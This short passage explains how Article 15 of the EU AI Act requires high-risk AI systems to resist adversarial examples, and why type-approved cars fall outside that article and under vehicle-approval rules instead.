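The EU's AI Act comes closest to naming the problem. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. It explicitly mentions adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err, and requires developers to take measures against them where appropriate. The Act doesn't specify how well those measures must work.

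Article 15 does not apply directly to type-approved cars, though. The Act as adopted in 2024 lists the EU's vehicle-approval laws in Section B of Annex I, and Article 2 exempts high-risk systems in products covered by those laws from most of the Act, including Article 15. Instead, the Act amends the vehicle laws to require the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new technical rules for AI safety components in vehicles. A duty to protect a car's sign classifier against adversarial examples would therefore have to come from those vehicle rules.
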